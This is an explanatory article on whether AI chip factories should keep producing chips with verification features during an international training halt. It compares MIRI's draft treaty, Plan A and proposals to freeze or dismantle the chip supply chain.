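# Whether to keep making AI chips during a training halt, so that new chips carry verification features

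## The decision about chip factories during a training halt

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic that artificial intelligence requires. The best-known AI chips are the data-center graphics processors (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. Companies use these chips for training and inference. Training makes a new model by adjusting the billions of numbers inside it until its output improves. Inference runs a finished model to get answers from it, such as when someone types a question into ChatGPT. A training halt is an agreed or imposed stop on training more capable models, during which people may still run existing ones.

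When a training halt began, factories would still be making AI chips, and governments would have to decide whether to let them continue. One view is that production can continue as long as outsiders can locate, license or meter every new chip. Owners replace old chips anyway, so every data center would eventually have chips that can be used to check compliance with the agreement. The other view is that production should stop, because a growing stock of chips would make a resumed race faster and more dangerous. As of early December 2026, no government has ordered or agreed to a training halt, so none has had to make this decision. Most people who have written on the subject have argued for part of one view, and few have argued for all of it.

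### What a halt forbids and what it permits

According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), such an agreement would locate and monitor a large fraction of the world's AI chips. Inspectors would check that the chips are used only for permitted work, such as inference on existing models, and not for large-scale training. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) distinguishes the power to restrict training from the power to restrict inference and post-training (further training after a model's first large run). Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of human extinction from AI. Which powers governments need depends on how late they act. If someone has already trained a dangerous model, a ban on training would not address the danger from that model, and governments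 would have to control who runs it and for what.

*AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists several places a halt could draw the line: hold each company at its present level, let companies that are behind catch up with the leader, ban progress past some dangerous capability, or cap the chips that one owner may hold or the computing power that may go into one training run. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests a blunter stopgap, in which the government could make companies spend all of their computing power on inference.

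Under a rule like that, companies would still have strong commercial reasons to buy chips, because more chips would let them sell more answers from existing models. So a halt on training does not by itself slow chip production, and it could last long enough for that production to matter a great deal. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040, with inspectors counting chips during those five years of production.

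### The calls for pacing in 2026

The question became practical in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter to the US government. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, interprets the letter as resting on the claims that the companies are close to completely automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that the option to "pace" the work is a good response. Fortune (2026) quotes the signatories' statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked for help building those tools, which is much less than asking for a halt.

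Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also said that development needs to slow down. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, wrote that this rare consensus faces obstacles from competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and pushback from President Trump. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes a structural difficulty too: each company can slow its own pace but not that of the others. Amodei calls the higher forms of global agreement unlikely.

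The measures that followed have been mostly voluntary. Six American companies signed a White House accord on 29 September, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories agreed in early December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. Canada, France and four other countries backed a declaration on AI safety in November, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States and China have not signed it.

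The closest thing to a halt is Anthropic's delay in pretraining (the first and most expensive stage of training) its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, in which he postpones pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller research runs continue in the meantime, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and Amodei would extend the delay if security has not improved enough by January. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may surpass people.

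"Pacing" can mean many things, and some versions of it would increase demand for chips. IFP calls the term vague and interprets it to mean that if automated research crosses a threshold of serious risk, companies should have incentives to move computing power and staff out of it and into safety research and serving existing models more widely. In the same report, IFP asks Congress to secure electricity and building permits for more American data centers, a position that favors keeping chip factories running.

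### Why training depends on large numbers of chips

A training run proceeds in steps that have to happen in order. Within a step, thousands of chips calculate side by side, but each one must share its results with all the others before the next step can start. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers) therefore has to fit into the combined memory of tens of thousands of GPUs that communicate as a single system. Chips scattered over many small sites with slow links between them are much less useful for training.

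OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips at the company's Stargate site in Texas, according to William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, an interview from November 2026. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to a book that argues for stopping the race to superintelligence, says that in mid-2025 an Nvidia H100 cost around $30,000 and drew about as much power as an average American home. A hundred thousand of them would therefore cost $3 billion, not counting the building, and use as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can pick out such sites, and the transmission lines that feed them are hard to bury without anyone noticing.

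Most plans for a halt work through chips because ideas are easier to hide than hardware that uses as much electricity as a power station produces. It would be difficult to conceal that hardware or disguise its purpose for half a year.

However, better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer chips, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* acknowledges that monitoring chips cannot stop people from developing such algorithms and training with them in a secret data center. Inference needs relatively few chips even now. The argument from scale is therefore strongest for the next large training run and weakens as research continues.

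### Who makes the chips

At most stages of making an AI chip, one or a few firms do nearly all the work. Nvidia and its competitors design the processors, but most of them own no factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic, the part of a chip that calculates. It uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light of very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which each weigh about 200 tons and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article in Mint by the economist Barry Eichengreen, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, adds that each machine travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and that its mirrors come from a single German firm, Zeiss.

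An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. The last step, called advanced packaging, joins the processor and the memory into one unit. TSMC dominates this step too with its CoWoS process, and according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, no alternative comes close in scale or yield.

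A government with influence over these few firms can control every new chip, but it can do much less about the old ones. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, new production is considerably easier to track than chips that have already been sold and distributed. Both sides of the debate over the factories rely on this difference. If all new chips pass through the same few plants, officials can either require a verification feature in every chip or stop production.

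It is less certain how long the bottleneck will last. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that plants capable of making frontier AI chips are currently too big and complicated to build in secret. Fithian thinks China has come closest to having its own supply chain but still depends on foreign components. *The Closing Window* raises the possibility, which it calls speculative, of a new manufacturing method that doesn't need giant factories. Some of the equipment that makes AI chips also makes phone chips, so any restriction has to distinguish between the two.

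### Governable chips, fleet turnover and hardware overhang

A governable chip is an AI chip with a built-in feature that lets an outside party check or limit where it is or what it does. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design with thousands of small security blocks spread through the chip. Each block checks for a current operating licence, a signed permission that expires unless renewed, and stops essential operations without one. An attacker would therefore have to defeat a great many blocks. Other features would do less, such as only helping to prove a chip's location, but might be ready sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) includes checks on whether exported chips have stayed where they should among the methods that governments could put in place in about a year.

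Fleet turnover is the replacement of installed chips by newer ones. Suppose a country has a million AI chips, and each year its data centers scrap the oldest 200,000 and install 200,000 governable ones. After one year a fifth of the chips are governable, and after five years all of them are. These figures are invented, and the real replacement rate is one of the main points in dispute. If the data centers keep the old chips running alongside the new ones, the governable share still rises but never reaches 100 percent.

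Hardware overhang is computing power that builds up during a halt, when nobody may train with it, and becomes available all at once if the halt ends. If a training run takes five months on 100,000 chips, a developer that comes out of the halt with 300,000 similar chips could finish it in about seven weeks. In practice it would take longer than that because the work would not divide perfectly, but the extra chips would still shorten the run. They also matter while the halt is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that when computing power grows during a pause that everyone respects, a country that cheated later would reach the frozen frontier sooner, even though the gap in capability between the two countries has stayed the same. The other country would have less time to notice and respond.

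### What governments could do with the factories

Governments would have roughly five courses open to them, from the loosest to the strictest:

1. Unrestricted production. Factories make whatever the market orders, and the halt relies on inspecting the data centers where the chips end up.
2. Production of governable chips only. Output may grow without limit, but no AI chip leaves a factory without the required feature.
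3. Replacement one for one. A data center may install a governable chip only when it gives up an old one, so the stock stays level. A newer chip does more work than the chip it replaces, so a rule that counts chips would still let computing power grow. A stricter rule would count in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100.
4. A production freeze. Nobody makes new AI chips for the length of the halt, though the plants stay intact and may go on making chips for other products.
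5. Dismantling. Governments take the specialized production lines apart, so that output could not recover quickly even if the halt collapsed.

These options differ a good deal in how hard they are to check. In July 2025, Barnett and his colleagues graded the necessary measures for technical readiness. Verifiably shutting down a plant got the top grade, meaning no technological hurdle, since satellite images and electricity use would reveal whether it was running. Inspecting a working plant, to hold it to a maximum number of chips or to authorized designs, got a middle grade because it would take significant effort. Verifying that new chips contain the specified governance features got the lowest grade, which was reserved for measures without even working prototypes. By those grades, governments could already verify a freeze at the time, but not a rule allowing only governable chips. The grades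 are more than a year old, though, and Barnett and his colleagues call them preliminary. They also put forward a moratorium on chip production in the same paper, so they are not neutral between the two.

Dismantling chip factories differs from freezing them mainly in how long a restart would take. The If Anyone Builds It supplement estimates that even an advanced country would need more than a decade to copy the present supply chain. Countries that still had their engineers and blueprints would presumably rebuild faster, but it would still take years, while a frozen plant might restart far sooner. That delay would appeal to anyone who fears a sudden end to the halt, but dismantling would also reduce the world's capacity to make phone chips.

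Some proposals don't fit neatly into any of the five. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday want to stop producing chips that can train frontier models and keep making chips that are practical only for inference. Owners would retire their old chips as the new ones arrived. This combines a freeze on training chips with fleet turnover for inference chips. It also builds the restriction into the chip's design, whereas the governable-chip proposals depend on continued checks by an outside party.

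## The case for continuing production

The argument for continuing production is that new chips would do useful work that the halt permits. Only a few plants make them, so inspectors could track every chip from the time it is made. Officials could forbid those plants to ship chips without the required verification features. Old chips wear out, so eventually only chips with those features would be left. If all of this is true, governments could check compliance more easily after five years of production than after five years of idle factories.

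Few people defend the whole chain of argument. Two detailed plans would let production continue, but each relies on only part of it. MIRI's draft treaty controls chips mainly by monitoring the buildings that house them. Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* with a pause from 2035 to 2040, calls for far more chips, mostly for reasons that have little to do with installing verification features.

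### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would stop large-scale AI training, possibly for decades. Article VI covers the chip factories.

Under that article, a technical body would monitor every plant that makes AI chips, from logic and memory fabrication through packaging, testing and assembly. Its inspectors would track each new chip until it reaches a declared data center. Where tracking isn't feasible, production would stop until acceptable monitoring is in place, while other plants would keep working. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit should leave room to replace aging chips and expand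 modestly for approved uses, while preventing a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement.

The agreement's trade rules are looser for AI chips than for the machines that make them. Chip sales within or between member countries carry a presumption of approval, though the technical body tracks them. Sales of chipmaking equipment between members need the consensus of the Executive Council, which has to weigh the risk that the buyer will divert the machines or withdraw from the agreement. Sales of either to countries outside the agreement carry a presumption of denial.

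Scher and colleagues justify the difference by how long each purchase lasts. An AI chip typically lasts only a few years, so selling one adds to a country's capacity for a short time, while chipmaking equipment can produce chips for many years. They worry especially about a country that joins, builds its own supply chain as a member in good standing, and then leaves.

The same rules give countries a reason to join. A member can make and own AI chips without other countries treating the chips as a threat that calls for a response. However, a country could get many of the benefits of AI without joining, by renting chips in member countries over the internet. Inspectors would be watching those chips, so renters couldn't use them to train a forbidden model. Scher and colleagues note that members could ban such rentals too. The incentive is also weaker for a country that can already make its own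 chips.

Scher and colleagues considered banning new AI chips altogether. A ban would make smuggling less likely, but people would lose the benefits of using new chips for permitted work. Inspectors would still have to confirm that plants had closed or were making only other kinds of chips. The researchers keep a ban as a fallback in case monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible.

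The agreement controls chips through their location. Any connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must sit in a declared facility under continuous inspection, where on-chip mechanisms are one of several tools inspectors may use. Article VI does not require chips to have built-in verification features before they can be sold. So the draft supports continued production, but not on the grounds that replacing old chips with new ones would add verification features to the fleet.

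Scher and Abecassis had helped propose a moratorium on chip production only a few months earlier, and they recognize that under the looser plan, other countries would have far less time to stop a member that broke the agreement than if governments had scrapped the chips and the supply chain. Scher and colleagues accept this because they want people to keep the benefits of existing models, and because they are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. Readers who doubt the verification or the willingness to enforce have good reason to prefer the moratorium.

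### Whether new chips would have enough permitted work

Under the draft agreement, AI chips could still be used to run existing models and for smaller training runs. The agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations), about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no approval. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

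That last use could be very valuable. In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, Rodriguez and Cox write that AI frozen at today's capabilities would still bring a transformation on the scale of the internet over 20 years. According to a commentary in Semafor, today's AI could also drive years of growth if frontier development stopped, but that growth would require more data-center capacity.

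The main objection is that a halt itself frees up a lot of chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 64 percent of its computing power for research that makes models more capable and 19 percent for serving customers. If the company cut that research to 19 percent, it could raise the share for customers to 51 percent, more than two and a half times as much, without buying any chips.

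This is a one-time gain, though. Growing demand would eventually use it up, and if nobody made new chips, the stock would shrink as old ones failed. The optional production limit in MIRI's draft seems about right, since it allows for replacement and some growth. The need for permitted work is a good argument for some production, but a much weaker one for letting factories make as many chips as customers order.

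Another problem is that chips that can run AI models can usually train them too. Scher and colleagues would address this with continuous inspection and require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify. Under that rule, new chips would be useful only if inspectors could verify what they were doing, so the value of further production depends on how good the checks are.

### Whether inspectors could follow every chip

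Most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, called five-nanometer, which Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run. They suggest monitoring the plants that make high-bandwidth memory and logic first, then the later steps up to server assembly, and also tracking key inputs such as EUV machines.

Their statement that Nvidia designs the "vast majority" of AI chips looks too strong. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* puts Nvidia's share of total AI computing power at over 60 percent, with Google and Amazon accounting for much of the rest. This matters little to the argument, because the inspectors would work in the plants, and all three companies use TSMC.

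Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post whose author wrote some of *AI 2040*, calls control of the chip supply "easy". The companies that design AI chips and the factories that make them are all in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of them. The two governments would tell these firms to sell only to licensed customers and would send auditors to check that they did.

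Arms control offers some precedent. In a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles and agreed to thirteen years of inspections at plants that had made them. Inspectors could weigh large vehicles leaving a plant and x-ray some of them. Scher and colleagues admit that chips are harder, because nobody can tell from the outside what a chip does. They also say that AI chips are easy to distinguish from phone chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialized circuits for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). Both statements can be true if inspectors can see the designs and the production line, so checking what leaves the plant would not be enough for chips, as it was for missiles.

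China's growing domestic supply chain is the main difficulty. The MIRI draft would deal with this by stopping production at any plant inspectors can't monitor. A country that wanted unmonitored chips would then need a secret plant, and plants that can make frontier chips are for now too big to hide. But the rule assumes China would let foreign inspectors into its factories.

Taiwan is also a difficult case, because it couldn't easily sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles. International inspectors visit Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States. Scher and colleagues think something similar could work for chip plants.

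### Whether factories could build the checks in

With inspectors already in the plants, it seems a small step to require a verification feature, also called a hardware-enabled mechanism, in every chip. Barnett and colleagues list this among their measures for chip manufacturing, along with watching for new plants being built and restricting the supply of machines and materials. They also describe Anthony Aguirre's plan, *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which would use such features to enforce limits on the computing power that goes into AI.

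The objection is that the features aren't ready, which is why Barnett and colleagues gave this measure a low grade. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a capable government trying to defeat them in secret. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since then, so they thought it would still take two to five years. Manufacturers would then need more time to put the mechanisms into new chips. If factories kept running throughout that period, they would add several years' worth of ordinary chips to the fleet without making it any easier to check.

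The MIRI draft addresses this objection by keeping ordinary chips at monitored sites. If good verification mechanisms were developed later, inspectors could check chips remotely, and owners would no longer need to gather them in declared facilities. This is a reasonable way to make continued production safer. But it weakens the argument that production should continue because new chips would carry verification features, since the monitored sites would provide all the verification for the first several years.

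Governments might be able to add verification features to existing chips sooner than they could replace them. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that technicians could retrofit the chips in one to two years if officials were already tracking them.

Plan A comes closer to the idea of a governable chip. Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, writes in its essay *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that American chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. Each government would in effect license the other's chips. The plan would also place each country's data centers within the other's reach.

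Cost is probably not a serious obstacle to making verification hardware a condition of continued production. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost several billion dollars, which would add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

### Whether old chips would stop mattering

Growth, as well as wear on old chips, raises the share of computing power held in new ones. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold per year since 2022. At that rate, roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power is always in chips less than a year old, even if no old chips are retired. If every new chip were governable, most of that computing power would be governable after a year.

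Scher and colleagues have a good answer to this, which is that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Suppose a country hides 200,000 chips when the world has 20 million, or 1 percent of the total. If factories then make another 180 million monitored chips, the hidden share falls to 0.1 percent, but the country can still train the same model with its 200,000 chips.

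So both plans would also search for the old chips. The MIRI draft gives members 120 days to find every group of chips above the 16-chip threshold and bring it into a declared facility. The draft does not rely on the remaining chips wearing out. A broken chip still counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction, and owners need permission to salvage its parts.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Investigators would find most of the chips outside the largest, most conspicuous data centers through sales records. The remaining 1.5 percent could be a lot of hardware. In a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, one participant cites a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project. The AI Futures Project calculates that a project using the untraced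 chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster.

Whether the factories stay open or close, a secret project would have equal trouble replacing hidden chips that fail, so this isn't a reason to continue production.

### Plan A's argument for adding computing power

The AI Futures Project describes Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, American and Chinese leaders delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They hold back new algorithms and let models improve mainly through larger training runs, which requires an enormous number of chips. Forethought calculates from the project's figures that total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

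The plan calls for AI to keep improving at a controlled pace, because more capable models could help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably pursue what people want. It also assumes the agreement will break down eventually, so it aims to avoid spending decades on the problem.

Developers can improve a model with better algorithms or with more computing power. People can copy algorithms, and under Plan A companies would have to publish their research anyway. A secret project would therefore benefit from every new algorithm, but it couldn't copy a hundred thousand chips. If most progress comes from chips, and inspectors know where the new chips are, the secret project falls further behind the legal ones each year.

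Extra computing power also lets developers use safer but less efficient methods. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before answering, and people can check that reasoning for signs of trouble. A smaller model might do equally well if it reasoned in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people can't read. Developers with plenty of chips could run the larger model with readable reasoning instead. Forethought, which disagrees with the plan's emphasis on chips, calls this advantage "a big deal".

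Plan A is a slowdown in which training continues under supervision, so its argument doesn't fully apply to a training halt. Nobody could use extra chips to train new models by safer methods until the halt ended. Chips would still be easier to guard than algorithms, but that is also a reason to think governments could stop chip production.

One objection is that Plan A would leave a hardware overhang if the agreement collapsed. The AI Futures Project answers that each country could then destroy the other's data centers. Forethought doubts that governments would do this and suggests the opposite of Plan A, with a ban on new chips and plants and slow improvement of models through software. A government that started this way could add chips later if needed, whereas one that started with chips would have to destroy valuable data centers to change course, and their owners would resist.

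The drawback of Forethought's alternative, as Plan A points out, is that software leaks. Forethought thinks governments could reduce the problem by improving security and favoring algorithms that work only on very large numbers of chips. Companies could also design software and hardware together, so that the software would run badly on anyone else's chips. Forethought leans toward starting with software but isn't sure which approach is safer.

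Another objection, raised in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, is that if governments suppress algorithmic progress for years while chips accumulate, someone who then finds an easy improvement can apply it to far more hardware. The same discovery would matter less if algorithms had advanced normally and the number of chips had grown slowly. A different commenter wanted as little computing power in the world as possible, because the safety research he trusts needs hardly any. One of the plan's authors replied that Plan S, a much longer shutdown that the scenario includes as an alternative, "might even be better than Plan A".

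Even the claim that chips are easier to control than algorithms can support either side. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, one participant argued that limiting computing power instead of algorithms would be more enforceable than the published plan. Another pointed out that algorithms, unlike chips, spread to secret projects. Both are probably right. Governments could enforce a limit on new chips more easily than a limit on algorithms, but each new algorithm that leaked would make a secret project's existing chips more useful.

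## The case for freezing or dismantling production

If governments can control new chips more easily than new algorithms, they could also stop chip production altogether. David Krueger, an AI researcher, recommended this to a committee of the Canadian parliament. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, his advice was to "stop building the chips and stop building and maintaining the factories that produce them". He said technical verification might involve, for example, a list of the AI systems that chips may run, or location tracking so that governments could recall the chips. He thinks such a scheme would be more complicated and less robust than stopping production. He also said that the world may have only a few years, which leaves no time to look for a perfect solution.

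Others who want to stop production disagree about how much to stop. Some want a hardware moratorium, which would halt the production and sale of new AI chips for data centers that train models. They would enforce it through export controls on EUV lithography machines and agreements with the companies that run chip plants. Existing chips would keep working, so people could still use today's AI.

Krueger (2026), in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, goes further and would get rid of advanced AI chips as well as the factories that make them, under an international commitment that lets countries check on one another. He thinks an agreement between the United States and China might be enough to bring other countries along. He expects the United States to be the main obstacle because it is far ahead and racing hard.

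The most drastic proposal came from a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*. Under it, China and US allies would destroy much of the existing stock of GPUs, the chip plants, the most advanced EUV machines and the equipment that makes those machines. The companies' teams would also break up, so that their shared know-how disappeared.

The idea of slowing a dangerous technology by restricting chip plants is not new. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an earlier essay, argues that global regulation of the plants could delay brain emulation, which means running a copy of a brain on a computer, because emulation needs enormous computing power and chip plants are few, expensive and vulnerable to government action.

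### Why factories are easier to police

An owner can spread AI chips across many small buildings. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and think sites with fewer than 100 would be hard to find. A chip plant can't be split into small sites like this. Supporters of a moratorium point out that a leading plant costs more than $20 billion and takes years to build.

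The newsletter Slow Boring proposes regulating AI through ASML. Nobody can supervise every AI researcher in the world, but the plants that make modern chips need ASML's EUV machines. Chinese plants, however, already make some AI chips without EUV. Export controls on the machines wouldn't close those plants, so a freeze would require the Chinese government to close them.

Stopping production would also avoid several problems with governable chips. If no new chips are made, nobody can smuggle them or disable their verification features. Inspectors wouldn't have to follow each chip from the plant to a data center, because any new AI chip would be a violation.

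The commenter who proposed dismantling the industry also argues that governments are better at controlling physical objects than research. In the commenter's hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset, and its model seems to get smarter, although standard benchmarks don't show it. The American regulator has only 200 staff, 50 of whom joined out of concern that a data center is harming fish. By the time the regulator makes progress with its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have probably copied the technique. The commenter concludes that rules on research could at best halve the speed of progress.

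Krueger thinks removing the hardware would also protect privacy. He objects to a documentary that presents AI policy as a choice between heavy government control and letting terrorists use AI to make biological weapons. Without advanced chips, he argues, governments wouldn't have to accept either. They might need to watch former industry workers for secret attempts to start again, but not the whole population. He worries that if AI gets cheaper and more dangerous each year, governments will drift toward mass surveillance, or panic after a disaster and start bombing data centers.

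A freeze can be hard to verify, though. Barnett and colleagues gave their top grade to checking that a plant had shut down completely, but some of the plants that make AI chips also make phone chips. If governments let those plants keep making phone chips, inspectors would have to go inside to see what they were producing. Checking for any AI chips at all is still simpler than tracking millions of legal ones, but it requires the same access to factories, which China might refuse.

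A freeze would also leave existing chips in place while algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing work needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, 100,000 chips could do after two years what would have taken 900,000 at the start. Openly released AI models trail the best closed models by a few months to a year and a half. A moratorium would deal with these models, as its supporters say, but only with those that need more computing power than the world already has. A freeze would therefore work better alongside a monitored training halt than in place of one.

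### How long a stopped industry takes to restart

Stopping chip production is appealing partly because production might be slow to restart. If the training halt collapsed while the plants were idle, countries would need time to build up their chip supply, and they could use that time to negotiate.

In Business Today's *Why chip fabs can't afford to stop* (2026), the consultant Pareekh Jain explains that a wafer, the silicon disc on which a plant makes chips, goes through up to 1,000 precise steps over several months and is often ruined if the process stops partway. The chipmaker NXP reports that even a split-second interruption to a plant's utilities forces staff to recheck the equipment and the chips. A planned freeze would be less wasteful than a sudden stop, because plants could finish the wafers in progress.

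Chip plants have recovered from disruptions fairly quickly. After an earthquake in Kumamoto, Japan, on 28 July 2026, the chipmaker Renesas began restarting its plant there on 4 August. It was back to full capacity for starting new wafers on 23 August, according to Renesas' *Update 5 (FINAL)* (2026). Recovery from a fire at another Renesas plant on 19 March 2021 took longer. The company restarted the damaged building on 17 April and reached its earlier production level on 24 June, about 14 weeks after the fire (Renesas, 2021). One February, NXP lost all utilities at two plants in Austin, Texas, and had to shut both down completely for the first time in more than 30 years there. It resumed initial operations within several weeks.

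These plants make less advanced chips than TSMC's leading plants, and none of them stood idle for long. Still, the accidents suggest that a frozen plant could restart within months if its owner maintained the machines and kept the staff. Because a wafer takes months to process, the first new chips would come somewhat later.

A plant that stood idle for five years would be harder to revive. Its engineers would have found other jobs, and if governments followed Krueger's advice to stop maintaining the factories, the machines would have deteriorated too. Krueger points out that no single TSMC employee knows how to make the most advanced chips, so the company can do it only as a team. He thinks this is why Chinese industrial espionage has failed to copy TSMC. If he is right, TSMC could also lose the ability by losing the team. A long freeze might then end up dismantling production, even if nobody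 had planned it.

If a government demolished a plant but left its suppliers alone, the owner would have to build a new one. According to McKinsey's *Semiconductors have a big opportunity—but barriers to scale remain*, plants in East Asia have reached volume production 28 to 32 months after construction began. Plants in Europe typically take 40 to 50 months, and some in the United States have taken more than 50.

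Destroying the whole supply chain would cause a much longer delay. The commenter who proposed this estimates that rebuilding it and training cutting-edge AI again would take 10 to 20 years. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more if governments decommissioned both the existing chips and the supply chain. Both are rough guesses, since no country has dismantled and rebuilt an industry like this. They also depend on governments destroying the machines that make the EUV machines and dispersing the people who know how to build them.

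A freeze that stops only AI chip production is the cheapest kind, but it provides the least protection. A plant that keeps making phone chips keeps its engineers, machines and suppliers, so it could switch back to AI chips soon after a halt collapsed. Only the far more destructive proposals would delay a return to AI chip production by a decade.

### What stopping production would cost

Krueger thinks people would give up little besides AI, because smartphones and laptops haven't improved much in the past decade. The commenter who proposed dismantling also expects no huge effects outside the AI industry. Supporters of a moratorium, however, acknowledge that data-center GPUs are also used for science, weather forecasting, medical imaging and finance. They put the total cost of a moratorium in the trillions of dollars and still think it is worth it.

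Krueger's estimate seems about right for the first few years of a freeze, because existing chips would keep running and a training halt would free many of them for other work. The harm would grow as chips wore out and nobody could replace them. Dismantling would do far more harm, because the same EUV machines print the advanced chips in phones and laptops. One Plan A author, imagining the world ten years after governments dismantled the supply chain, wrote that people would have "learned to live without computers". That sounds exaggerated, since older plants could still make older kinds of chips, but the harm would be much greater than Krueger estimates.

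If SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron had to stop making high-bandwidth memory for AI chips, they could presumably shift some of that capacity to the ordinary memory in phones and computers, which might make those devices cheaper for a while. But the companies would lose some of their most valuable sales.

Taiwan would probably suffer more than any other economy of its size. Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of the market for the most advanced logic chips at around 90 percent. Under a freeze, TSMC could keep making phone chips, but dismantling would end that business too. Taiwan would also have little say if the United States and China negotiated the agreement without it.

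Investors would lose a lot of money. Supporters of a moratorium acknowledge that AI investment supplied between 20 and 40 percent of American economic growth in 2025. The commenter who proposed dismantling expects a huge stock market crash, but first guessed that it would be at most twice as large as the one Plan A would cause. Plan A would also disappoint investors who had expected rapid growth from AI.

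Another participant in the discussion thought this was too low. Investors tend to value money they will receive in ten years at more than half of what the same amount is worth now. A ten-year delay to an AI boom would therefore cost them less than half its value, while a hundred-year delay could cost them most of it. At a real interest rate of 2 percent, for example, the ten-year delay would remove about 18 percent of the value and the hundred-year delay about 86 percent. The commenter conceded the point but argued that investors would fear a permanent stop under Plan A as well. The commenter now guessed that Plan A's crash would be 30 to 50 percent as large as the one from dismantling, so dismantling would cost investors two to three times as much.

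The halt itself would cause some of this loss, whatever governments did with the factories, because share prices would fall as soon as investors stopped expecting more capable AI. A production freeze would add the lost sales of new chips, which could still be large if demand for existing models kept growing.

Governments might have to compensate plant owners. Scher and colleagues, discussing the transfer of chips to monitored sites, note that the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets the government take private property for public purposes only if it pays for it. The owners of demolished plants would have a much larger claim than the owners of relocated chips. Krueger suggests that governments buy out the companies and also buy back chips, perhaps paying well above the market price for any that officials hadn't accounted for. Besides being fairer, the buybacks would give people a reason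 to hand in hidden chips.

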